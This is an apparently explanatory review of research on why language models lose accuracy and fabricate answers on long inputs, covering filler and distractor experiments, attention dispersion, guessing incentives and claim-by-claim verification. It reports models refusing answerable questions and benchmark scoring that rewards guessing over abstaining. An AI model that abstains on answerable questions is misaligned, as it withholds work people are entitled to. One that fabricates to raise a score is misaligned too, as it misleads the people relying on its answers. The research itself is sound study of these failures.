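On the multiple-choice questions, the model lost 19 to 24 points with every type of filler, so the content of the essays mattered little. On addition, it lost 85 points with essays and 20 with blanks in front. If the loss with blanks in front is due to length alone, length accounts for about four-fifths of the loss on multiple-choice questions and about a quarter of the loss on addition.

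The masked results are harder to interpret. In mathematics, masked filler hurt performance more than visible essays did. The model's training probably never included a gap of 30,000 masked positions, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop. The same could be true of 30,000 blanks in a row.

The experiment did not measure fabrication, since every problem had an answer. In the paper's example of a failure, a model abstained unnecessarily. With 25,000 spaces in the input, it correctly worked out that one variable was 100, then wrote that it did not have the variable's value and could not solve the problem.

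Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the evidence, then receives only the recited text and the question in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The gain is useful in practice, but the remedy both makes the model look up the evidence and shortens the prompt, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

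### Larger and newer models

The large losses occurred in two small open-weight models. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points and gained 6 in mathematics. Du and colleagues did not run the recital check on commercial models, partly because some refused to recite long inputs, so the phrase "despite perfect retrieval" applies only to the two small models.

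Claude is an exception, but its results are doubtful. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Replies had to consist of only an option number, so many of Claude's may not have named an option. The paper also gives Claude the same four figures for addition and programming, which looks like a copying error.

*GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over networks of facts, covers more recent models and far longer inputs. Between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 38–44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but an 11-point fall would matter to users, and the test seems to have had too few questions to distinguish it from chance. The shortest inputs were 200,000 tokens, so the test cannot show any loss at shorter lengths. Like the Du experiment, it scored only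 accuracy.

### One distractor, then four

For *Context Rot*, Chroma tested 18 models on finding planted facts and on related tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if people believe that long inputs work badly. But it published its code, and others can repeat the tests.

One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The planted sentence gave the advice to write every week. Chroma wrote four distractors, including one with the best tip from a college professor and one with the worst advice from the classmate. It then compared inputs that had the planted sentence alone, with one distractor, or with all four.

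Each distractor is only one sentence, so adding distractors barely changes the length. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The same number of distractors lowered accuracy more as the filler grew. Some distractors lowered accuracy more than others, and the same two appeared most often in the models' wrong answers.

This is good evidence that distractors and length make each other's effects worse, but it comes from very few test sentences. Chroma made 194,480 model calls in all, yet the distractor test used only one planted sentence and four distractors for each of two topics. Testing at 11 positions and eight lengths gives a precise result for those sentences, but different ones could have produced a larger or smaller effect.

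Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the filler, which keeps the length and the words the same. All 18 models did better on average with the shuffled text. Chroma had expected the opposite, because it thought an odd sentence would stand out more in a coherent essay. A planted sentence may be easier to notice among disconnected sentences, but Chroma offers no firm explanation.

### Abstaining or answering wrongly

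Chroma calls wrong answers hallucinations, but the text always contained the planted fact, so a model that recommended the professor's tip had misread the text rather than fabricated an answer.

When distractors were present, Claude models tended to abstain, whereas GPT models tended to answer wrongly. In a test on chat histories, Chroma gave models 306 questions with either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the model families did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they abstained more often on the full history. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

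A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model has become more likely to fabricate answers. If longer inputs make a model refuse answerable questions more often, its fabrication rate might stay the same or even fall. The chat-history results can't show whether fabrication rises, because Chroma removed the questions that had no answer. The full histories also contained distractors, so this comparison doesn't isolate length.

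### Questions that share no words with the answer

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues designed *NoLiMa* (2025) to prevent models from succeeding by word matching. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the planted sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki to connect the sentence to the question.

GPT-4o, one of the best performers on NoLiMa, scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues attribute such drops to the difficulty of finding the relevant passage in a long text when its wording doesn't match the question's. NoLiMa measures accuracy only on questions about facts that are present in the text.

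Smaller models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them on NoLiMa and on a more conventional task, answering questions from a collection of documents. The table shows their accuracy in percent without the paper's modifications.

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
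| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, document questions | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, document questions | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

As the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost about half of its score on NoLiMa and a tenth of its score on the document questions. The tasks differ in more than word overlap. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's pairs require outside knowledge, such as where a museum is. Missing knowledge could explain why the small models score poorly even at 4,000 tokens. It explains the drop with length less well, because lengthening the text does not remove knowledge from the model, and GPT-4o's 99.3% shows that it had nearly all the knowledge it needed.

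Chroma tried to vary the wording more gradually. It wrote eight planted sentences for one question and measured how close each was in meaning to the question by using software to convert the texts into lists of numbers and compare them. On short inputs, the better models could find even the least similar sentences. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar ones. The experiment supports NoLiMa's result while relying less on outside knowledge.

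In its version, Chroma chose topics that were common in the filler so that the planted sentences would blend in. Adding filler therefore probably added passages on the same topic, and those passages may have caused some of the loss that Chroma attributes to length. The published distractor charts mostly avoid this problem because they show results for the planted sentence about writing advice in a collection of research papers.

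*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* extends NoLiMa's material to inputs of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question. It attributes long-context errors mainly to failure to find the evidence, whereas Du and colleagues found large losses even when the evidence was easy to find. Both could be right, because Du and colleagues put the evidence in a single block at the top, while NoLiMa places one sentence inside a book and words it so that it shares few words with the question.

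### Changing length and distractors separately

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of length from that of distractors. Each input has one Wikipedia passage that answers the question, and other passages fill the remaining space, up to a total of 128,000 tokens. Some of these are "hard" distractors, passages that a keyword search ranked as relevant but that do not contain the answer. The rest are either random Wikipedia passages or a few repeated sentences about grass and sky. The share of hard distractors can therefore be changed without changing the length.

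Accuracy fell most when the first hard distractors replaced the harmless filler. To measure this, Gao and colleagues calculate a drop ratio:

(accuracy with 0% hard − accuracy with 10% hard) ÷ (accuracy with 0% hard − accuracy with 100% hard).

If each distractor did equal harm, the first tenth of them would cause 10% of the total loss. For Qwen2.5-7B on one question set at 128,000 tokens, they caused 58%.

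The first tenth of a context this long is 12,800 tokens, or roughly 85 to 130 distractors at 100 to 150 tokens per passage, so the paper's comparison to a drop of ink in water understates the amount. The result shows that the first hundred or so distractors do more harm than the next hundred. It doesn't show that one or two are enough to do harm, and Chroma's test is better evidence for that.

A second experiment tested the effect of length. Gao and colleagues started with 131,000 tokens, 20% of which were hard distractors, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens remained. By their figures, the hard distractors took up about 26,000 tokens at every step, so only the amount of unrelated text changed. Accuracy rose as that text was removed, so in this test greater length lowered accuracy even with the number of hard distractors held constant.

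They also did the reverse, starting with 80% hard distractors and removing only those. Down to 47,000 tokens, the gain was almost the same as from removing random passages. Removing hard distractors helped more only below that length, as their share approached zero. For a company with hundreds of similar leases, this suggests that leaving out half would help mainly by shortening the input, and that the search step would have to exclude nearly all the irrelevant leases to do much better.

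These removal tests used only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are old and small by 2026 standards, so the size of the effects may not carry over to current commercial models. A judge model marked the answers, and a manual check of 400 answers found that it had rejected 17 correct ones, too few to explain the main pattern.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) supports the finding on distractors with a different kind of material. It gave models 300 records totalling about 20,000 tokens, one of which held the answer, and varied how confusingly similar the others were to it. Accuracy depended on that similarity even with the number of records and the length held constant. Both papers measured accuracy on answerable questions.

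### What happens when the fact is absent

*ClinTraceBench* (2026) measures fabrication but doesn't separate its causes. It includes 1,500 questions about facts missing from patients' records, which it presents as dialogues. The table gives the fabrication rates, in percent, when models received no record, only the last visit, or the full record.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
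|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 64.5 | 11.7 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.5 | 10.5 | 30.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 100.0 | 0.6 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 79.6 | 7.4 | 25.3 |

All four models fabricated more with the full record than with the last visit, by 9 to 20 percentage points. With 1,500 questions, sampling error is unlikely to produce differences that large. But the earlier visits add information about the same patient as well as length, so a model asked about an unrecorded dose might give one from an earlier prescription. Fabrication was even higher when the models received a structured timeline of the record. If the timeline was shorter than the dialogues, as such summaries usually are, length alone cannot explain the differences in fabrication.

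In the clinical study *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, models did better on unanswerable questions with selected passages than with full records. With passages selected by hybrid search, they handled 30.9% of these questions correctly, about twice the full-record figure. Hybrid search also gave the highest accuracy of any method on answerable questions, 63.1%, which suggests that the models were not simply abstaining more on everything.

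The report on the model *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) suggests that training can reduce the harm from distractors. Adding documents that lacked the answer lowered the model's scores on general-knowledge questions by 30–40% compared with the questions alone. After training on examples with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%. However, the model was supposed to answer these questions from memory, so answering without support from the documents was correct behavior in this test.

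No experiment published in 2026 appears to vary length and the number of distractors independently on absent-fact questions. Setiawan varied the quality of the passages on questions that called for abstention, but always supplied five passages. *MUDDLE* (2026) surrounds a source document with two or four others, either similar or random. This separates the effect of similarity from that of the number of documents, but the source document stays in the input.

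We can therefore only infer that any of these factors raises fabrication. The inference is strongest for distractors, because they supply a specific wrong answer to copy, and Chroma found that models copied them even when the right answer was available. It is weaker for length alone, because blank filler contains nothing to copy, and long inputs caused abstention in both the Du example and Claude's replies about chat histories. For wording, none of these experiments shows whether a model that misses a disguised fact would also make up an answer when the fact is missing.

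Gao and colleagues' design could test this directly with a small change. They already check that the hard distractors do not contain the answer, so removing the one passage that does would turn every question into an absent-fact question. A tester could then compare fabrication rates across input lengths and shares of distractors. The questions would have to be about invented people or companies, as RIKER's are.

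## Why finding a planted fact stays easy while absent facts get harder

A model that can find a single sentence among 200,000 tokens may still fail to notice when that sentence is missing, for at least four possible reasons. A longer text contains more false matches, or passages that look like an answer, and it may spread the model's attention more thinly. When the fact is missing, there is no correct passage for the model to attend to, and training may have taught it to answer when it should abstain. False matches are the simplest explanation for why fabrication can rise while recall stays high, and training probably explains much of the difference between models. The evidence for all four is indirect, because no experiment published in 2026 appears to test any of them on absent-fact questions at long lengths.

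### More passages that could pass for an answer

A model has to rank the right passage above all the others to answer a question about a fact that is in the text. When the fact is absent, the model has to reject every passage in order to abstain, so each added passage is another chance for error.

An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. Its numbers illustrate the argument and don't come from data on any real model. Suppose a language model gives every document a score for how well it seems to match the question, and the scores work as follows:

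- The scores of distractors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.
- The score of a document that contains the answer follows a normal distribution with a mean of 6.
- Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.
- The model answers from the highest-scoring document if its score is above 3.5, and otherwise abstains.

A distractor has about one chance in 4,300 of scoring above 3.5. With *N* distractors, the chance that at least one does so is

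1 − (1 − 0.000233)^*N*.

The table uses the numbers of documents in the first RIKER study.

| Documents | False answers when the fact is absent | Correct answers when it is present |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (32,000 tokens) | 2.5% | 99.4% |
| 369 (128,000 tokens) | 8.2% | 99.3% |
| 637 (200,000 tokens) | 13.8% | 99.3% |

The fabrication rate rises more than fivefold, but results on a planted-fact test would barely change. The highest distractor score typically rises from about 2.5 with 110 distractors to about 3.1 with 637. That is much closer to the cut-off of 3.5, but still far below the right document's average of 6.

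Raising the cut-off to 4 would reduce false answers with 637 documents from 13.8% to 2.0%, but the model would also abstain on 2.3% of questions about facts that are present, up from 0.6%. Telling a model not to make things up may work similarly, which would fit the over-refusal that Ebrahimzadeh and Salili measured with their stricter prompt.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* proves a related theorem about present facts. The theorem also assumes normally distributed distractor scores, and it caps the score of the right passage. To keep accuracy at a fixed level above guessing, that cap has to rise roughly in line with √(2 × log *N*) standard deviations for *N* distractors. This grows slowly, from 3.1 for 110 distractors to 3.6 for 637, so a model that starts with a comfortable margin can keep finding present facts even after many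 more distractors are added. The paper presents the theorem as a stress test, not as a claim that real models' scores are normally distributed.

### Where the false-match account fits poorly

The example treats all documents as equally likely to mislead, but a model is unlikely to take a pet deposit from a staff review. If only the leases count, there are 10 distractors at 32,000 tokens and 60 at 200,000, and the rate of false answers rises from 0.2% to 1.4%. The increase is still about sixfold, but the rates are far too low to explain RIKER's. The theorem has the same problem because its *N* counts only distractors that could plausibly compete with the right passage, and nobody knows that number for a real collection.

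The example also treats the scores as independent. Leases from one template resemble each other, so if one looks like a match for a question, many others may too. False answers would then increase more slowly than in the table. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the first distractors lower accuracy on present facts far more than later ones do.

The fabrication rates that Roig measured in March 2026 fit the example only loosely. In the example, fabrication rises by nearly equal amounts between the three lengths, 5.7 and then 5.6 percentage points. Most of the increase Roig measured came after 128,000 tokens, and some models fabricated less at 128,000 than at 32,000. Adding distractors can't cause such a drop in the example unless the model also becomes more cautious.

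*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) shows that a model's ability to retrieve a planted fact depends on the surrounding text. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at lengths up to 32,000 tokens. When statements in the same form replaced the filler, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

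Most of that fall came from statements that gave the same river a different code. Nothing in such a text marks one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The fall is therefore weaker support for false matches than it looks. Inputs of up to 2,048 tokens that gave codes only for other things did little harm, with accuracy of 97% to 100% across five small models.

An absent-fact question resembles the harmless case, because the text gives codes for other things and none for the river. Liu's results show that models rarely answer with one of those other codes when the right one is available, but every input contained the river's code, so the results don't show what a model does when that code is missing.

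### Attention spread over more tokens

A language model draws information from its input through attention. It has many attention heads, components that each give every token a score and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. The usual conversion is the softmax function, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If one relevant token scores *d* points higher than each of the other tokens, and there are *n* tokens in all, its weight is

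*e*^*d* ÷ (*e*^*d* + *n* − 1).

With *d* = 10, the relevant token's weight is 0.41 at 32,000 tokens, 0.15 at 128,000 and 0.10 at 200,000. Its score is unchanged, but the other tokens together take a larger share of the weight. To keep its weight at 0.41, the token would need an advantage of 11.8 at 200,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives that the advantage must grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the weight constant.

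Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that this dispersion is unavoidable if scores stay within fixed limits, because every weight must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. They also show that scores stay within such limits in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models.

The effect was tested on a tiny model with a single attention head, trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights without retraining raised accuracy at 1,024 items only to 57.7%, probably because a wrong item more often got the highest score in a large set, which sharper weights can't correct. If so, some errors that seem to come from attention being spread too thin are actually false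 matches.

Real models need not follow the formula at the lengths people use. The theorem guarantees dispersion only for a long enough input, which may be far longer than any context window. The length required depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores, which limits *d*. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.7 across heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. By the formula, a head with a spread of 5.7 could give one token at most 7% of its weight even at 4,000 tokens, while a head with a spread of 14.8 could still give it up to 93% at 200,000.

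A few such heads may be enough. According to *DySCO* (2026), fewer than 5% of a model's heads are "retrieval heads", which concentrate on earlier tokens and copy them. A model also has many layers, so an early layer can gather the information in a passage before a later one looks it up. Training on long texts can teach a model to give relevant tokens a larger advantage, whereas the tiny model's training inputs had at most 16 items. Some designs also prevent dispersion by replacing softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero.

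Liu's measurements suggest that attention matters but that length alone reduces it only slightly. The attention weight on the right statement accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the five models lost on the correct answer, while length accounted for 2% to 8%. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no probability until the weight fell to about 0.35, and then its losses rose steeply. Such a threshold could explain why planted-fact scores stay near perfect even as attention to the fact decreases. But Liu observed the weights without changing them, so the experiment doesn't establish that low attention caused the errors.

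Liu also repeated Du and colleagues' masked-filler test. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's retrieval accuracy fell by 46 points when the filler was masked, but did not fall when the same filler was visible. This supports the suspicion that an unfamiliar gap in the input, rather than length, caused part of the losses in the original test.

Thin attention does not directly explain fabrication, because when a fact is absent there is no relevant token whose weight could shrink. Dilution should therefore damage recall first. It might still harm abstention indirectly. To conclude that a lease has no pet clause, a model may have to combine weak signals from the whole lease, and those could get lost in a long input. GLM-4.6's results at 200,000 tokens, where grounding accuracy fell sharply and fabrication rose sharply, look more like lost signals than like false matching.

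### A gap has no tokens

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposed that models are poor at noticing omissions because attention can only give weight to tokens that exist. A model can find the sentence stating a pet deposit, but a missing pet clause leaves no tokens for it to find.

In the benchmark, a model compares a text with a copy that lacks about a tenth of its lines or numbers, and lists what is missing. The 4,302 tests use poems, number sequences and code changes, and the inputs average only 5,000 tokens. The F1 score falls if the model misses a removed line or lists one that is still there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6, GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 and GPT-4o scored 42.0. Mixtral-8x7B scored 14.7, although it has a perfect planted-fact score at the same length.

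As a control, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter instead of removing lines. Three models identified the insertions in poems almost perfectly and scored at least 86.2 on code changes. But a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem or in code, which also made the control easier.

They then put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something, which gave the model a token to attend to at each gap. The table shows the average scores.

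| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 52.1 |

All three models improved by 16 to 22 points. The explanation predicts this, but markers also show how many gaps there are and where they are. They would help a person compare two printed poems too, and a person's difficulty with that task has nothing to do with softmax, so the result is weaker evidence about attention than it first appears.

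Length mattered most in poems, where it accounted for an average of 55% of the variation in three models' scores, compared with 19% in number sequences and 8% in code. Even the longest inputs were short compared with RIKER's.

Someone asking about a lease has no complete original to compare it with, but a list of the clauses leases usually contain could serve the same purpose.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that an automatic search to improve a judge model's prompt for checking clinical notes produced this kind of list. The winning prompt told the judge to list what the note should contain so that it could check for each item. The paper also points out that an evaluator can't use AbsenceBench's markers, because placing them requires knowing what is missing.

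A model's architecture can explain fabrication only in part. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared five pairs of models with the same training data and similar size. Each pair had a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba model, which does not. The Mamba models adopted misleading information from the input less often, but they failed just as often on questions they had to answer from memory. Attention may therefore contribute to wrong answers based on misleading input, but a model that lacks the knowledge can invent an answer without attention. Both model families are old by 2026 standards, and the experiment did not use long documents.

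### When guessing scores better than abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers reward models for guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to $500 being the right pet deposit. Answering earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model that maximises its score will always answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and one gave partial credit.

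They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If *t* is the confidence a model should have before it answers, the penalty is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. For a model with confidence *c*, answering earns an average of

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). The guess of $500 would then lose an average of 2.2 points, and the model would do better to abstain.

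Absent-fact questions change the incentive in another way, because abstaining on them earns a point. Suppose the model also assigns a 60% probability to the lease setting no deposit. On a test that credits correct abstentions, abstaining would earn an average of 0.6 points and answering only 0.2. The same model with the same probability estimates should therefore behave differently on the two kinds of test. If its developer optimised it only for the usual kind, it may never have learned to abstain.

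Kalai and colleagues analyze incentives and do not measure how much fabrication the benchmarks cause. But there is evidence that training matters. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions both with and without sufficient text, which doubled the share of multi-hop pairs it passed. Roig suspects that training also explains the large differences between models on RIKER.

Incentives to guess and false matches could together explain why fabrication rises with input length. A longer text contains more passages that could be mistaken for the answer, and a model that tends to answer will use one. Incentives alone do not explain the rise, since a test rewards guessing equally at 32,000 and 200,000 tokens.

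*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found this kind of pattern in artificial tasks where a model had to connect a name with its value far away in the text. When models failed, they usually gave a wrong candidate instead of refusing. Restating the correct pairing near the question raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 of 400 to 399 of 400 in one long-distance test. These errors are misreadings, since the answer was always in the text, but they show that a model that fails to find something may still answer instead of abstaining.

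### Familiar names can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. One group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Other features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress this group.

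When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppressed the refusal and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated those features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several familiarity features were weakly active, which suggests that the model had learned his name but none of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually refused.

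Their interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* gives some independent support for that mechanism, since it also found internal signals for whether a model recognises a person or a film.

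These findings complicate the idea that answering is simply a habit. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default, and recognising something in the question triggered an answer. The questions all tested knowledge from training, not from a supplied text. If names in a document can trigger the same recognition, repeated mentions of the same people in a long collection could increase fabrication. RIKER's documents share names in this way, but nobody appears to have looked for recognition features in a model reading them.

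### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could apply to the same model, but they predict different results when a tester asks about a pet deposit that a lease does not set and changes one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| False matches | Replace unrelated text with leases that set a deposit, at constant length | More fabrication, with amounts copied from those leases |
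| Thin attention | Add neutral text only | More fabrication, and recall falls too |
| Nothing to attend to | Mark the place where a clause is missing, without naming the clause | Less fabrication, although the distractors remain |
| Habit of answering | Train the model with credit for abstaining | Less fabrication at every length |
| Familiar names | Mention the tenant more often, without adding any deposits | More fabrication about that tenant |

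Two existing results count against explaining fabrication only by distractors or by attention spread thinly over many tokens. One is from *ClinTraceBench*, where three of four models fabricated far more when they received no patient record than when they received the full one. An empty input has no similar passages and hardly any tokens to compete for attention, so the models' habit of answering is a better explanation.

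In the other result, from Eliav, five models never fabricated, although many entries in the invented world presumably resembled the missing ones. The models refused often near their length limits, which weakens the evidence there but not at moderate lengths. So some models, under some instructions, can overcome whatever difficulty distractors and long inputs create.

Roig could run part of the familiarity test on existing data by reporting the two kinds of absent-fact question separately. If familiar names make models less likely to abstain, models should fabricate more when asked about a fee missing from a real lease than about a lease between parties who appear nowhere in the documents. False matches could produce the same difference, because a real party's lease resembles the question more closely. Separating these explanations would also require checking whether fabrication depends on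 how often the documents name the party or on how many other leases set a fee.

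## Checking an answer claim by claim against its source

A program can score RIKER because each reply is a name, a number or "Unknown". Ordinary answers run to several sentences, and one sentence can contain both a correct rent and an invented deposit. Claim-by-claim verification splits such an answer into short statements, and a verifier, either a model or a person, checks each one against passages of the source. This method is good for locating invented details but less reliable for measuring how often a model fabricates. The score depends on how finely the tester splits the answer, and the verifier also makes errors. With the error rates one study measured for GPT-5.1, a true fabrication rate of 5% would appear as about 35%.

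### Six claims about a lease

Suppose someone asks for the main terms of a tenant's lease, and a model gives this invented answer:

> Mara Voss rents the flat from Harlow Properties for $2,400 a month. Her lease began on 1 March 2025 and lasts two years. She may sublet only with the landlord's written consent. The lease also sets a $500 pet deposit, which seems reasonable.

The lease confirms the parties and the rent, and its term runs from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2027. It forbids subletting without the landlord's written consent and has no clause about pets. Checking the answer takes six steps:

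1. Select the statements that evidence could confirm or refute. "Which seems reasonable" is an opinion, so it goes.
2. Split the rest into claims.
3. Restore the context that each claim has lost. "She" becomes "Mara Voss", and "two years" becomes "two years from 1 March 2025".
4. Find passages that might bear on each claim. A verifier can read a short lease whole, but a source too long for the verifier needs a search.
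5. Decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither, which counts as "not found".
6. Combine the verdicts into a score or a warning.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Mara Voss rents the flat from Harlow Properties | Supported |
| Mara Voss's rent is $2,400 a month | Supported |
| Mara Voss's lease began on 1 March 2025 | Supported |
| Mara Voss's lease lasts two years from 1 March 2025 | Supported |
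| Mara Voss may sublet the flat only with the landlord's written consent | Supported |
| Mara Voss's lease sets a $500 pet deposit | Not found |

The lease supports five of the six claims, or 83%. If the answer had wrongly stated the rent as $2,100, the verdict on that claim would be "contradicted" instead of "not found".

Splitting a sentence carelessly can change the score. Suppose step 2 splits the fifth claim into "Mara Voss may sublet the flat" and "Subletting requires the landlord's written consent". The lease contradicts the first, although the original sentence was correct. The score falls to five out of seven (71%).

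Losing a name in step 3 can have the opposite effect. If the last claim reads only "The lease sets a $500 pet deposit" and the source is a whole archive, the search may return a different lease that does set one. The verifier then marks the claim supported, and the answer scores 100% despite its invented deposit.

### What the supported share leaves out

The usual score is

supported share = supported claims ÷ all claims checked.

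*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied claim-by-claim checking to biographies of 183 people written by three commercial systems. Paid annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia, which supported 58.3% of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would have hidden much of the detail.

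Min and colleagues calculate the share for each answer and then average over all answers, leaving out abstentions. An answer with one claim therefore counts as much as an answer with 40.

The share of supported claims is hard to interpret without the number of claims. In a later automatic test, two small models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a share of about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 claims on average and Vicuna's 46. Alpaca therefore averaged roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per biography, while Vicuna averaged roughly 18 and 28. A reader who wants more information might prefer Vicuna, and one who has to correct every error might prefer Alpaca.

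A model can also raise its share of supported claims by writing less or by adding safe statements. A reply that gave only Mara Voss's rent would score 100%. Adding four trivial claims to the longer answer, such as that Mara Voss is a tenant, would raise its score from 83% to 90%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts along with the share.

Neither of those figures shows whether the answer covers the question. To measure that, a tester can list the facts that a full answer needs and calculate

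coverage = needed facts given correctly ÷ all needed facts.

If the list for the lease has the landlord, the rent, the start date, the length, the subletting rule and who is responsible for repairs, the example answer covers five of the six facts and the reply with only the rent covers one.

The number of claims also depends on the splitter. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitting methods across six test settings. The FActScore prompt averaged 22.9 claims, and the paper's own trained model averaged 8.1. If an invented detail ends up in a single claim, it lowers the supported share by about 4 percentage points with the FActScore prompt and 12 with the trained model. Supported shares are therefore comparable only when the same splitter produced the claims.

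The formula also gives every claim equal weight, although an invented deposit in a lease could matter far more than a wrong start date. It assumes, too, that the source does not contradict itself, which may not be true of a lease. If a later amendment raised the rent to $2,550, a verifier that found only the original clause would still mark $2,400 as supported.

### From paid annotators to small verifiers

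Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions that retrieve Wikipedia passages and ask a language model whether each fact is true. They report that these versions estimate the share of supported facts with an error of less than two percentage points. However, that figure uses the best method for each of the three systems, and no single method stayed within two points for all of them. The method that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT estimated PerplexityAI's share at 61.6%, compared with 71.5% when checked by hand.

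An average can also be accurate when many individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a method based on a small LLaMA model, but it mostly erred by marking unsupported facts as supported, which made its average too high. The LLaMA method's average was more accurate because its false alarms and misses roughly cancelled out. A tester who wants to find the invented deposit needs correct verdicts on individual facts.

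A claim is particularly laborious to check when the source doesn't mention it. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. In seven, they had to read the whole Wikipedia page to confirm the error, often because the page did not mention something it would have mentioned if true. Three of the 30 were annotation errors, usually because the supporting statement was on a different page. An automatic verifier that receives only a few passages has the same problem, since it cannot determine whether the fact is missing from the source or the search failed to find it.

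*MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to construct training examples with realistic factual errors, then trained small models on them to check every fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences. The best model has 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. This makes it practical to check every claim in a long answer, but the verdicts are not necessarily reliable, because GPT-4 also made mistakes.

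### Errors that splitting introduces

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared four methods for splitting Microsoft Copilot's answers into claims, including their own method, Claimify. They measured whether each claim followed from the answer and how many of the answer's checkable details the claims covered.

| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details covered |
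|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
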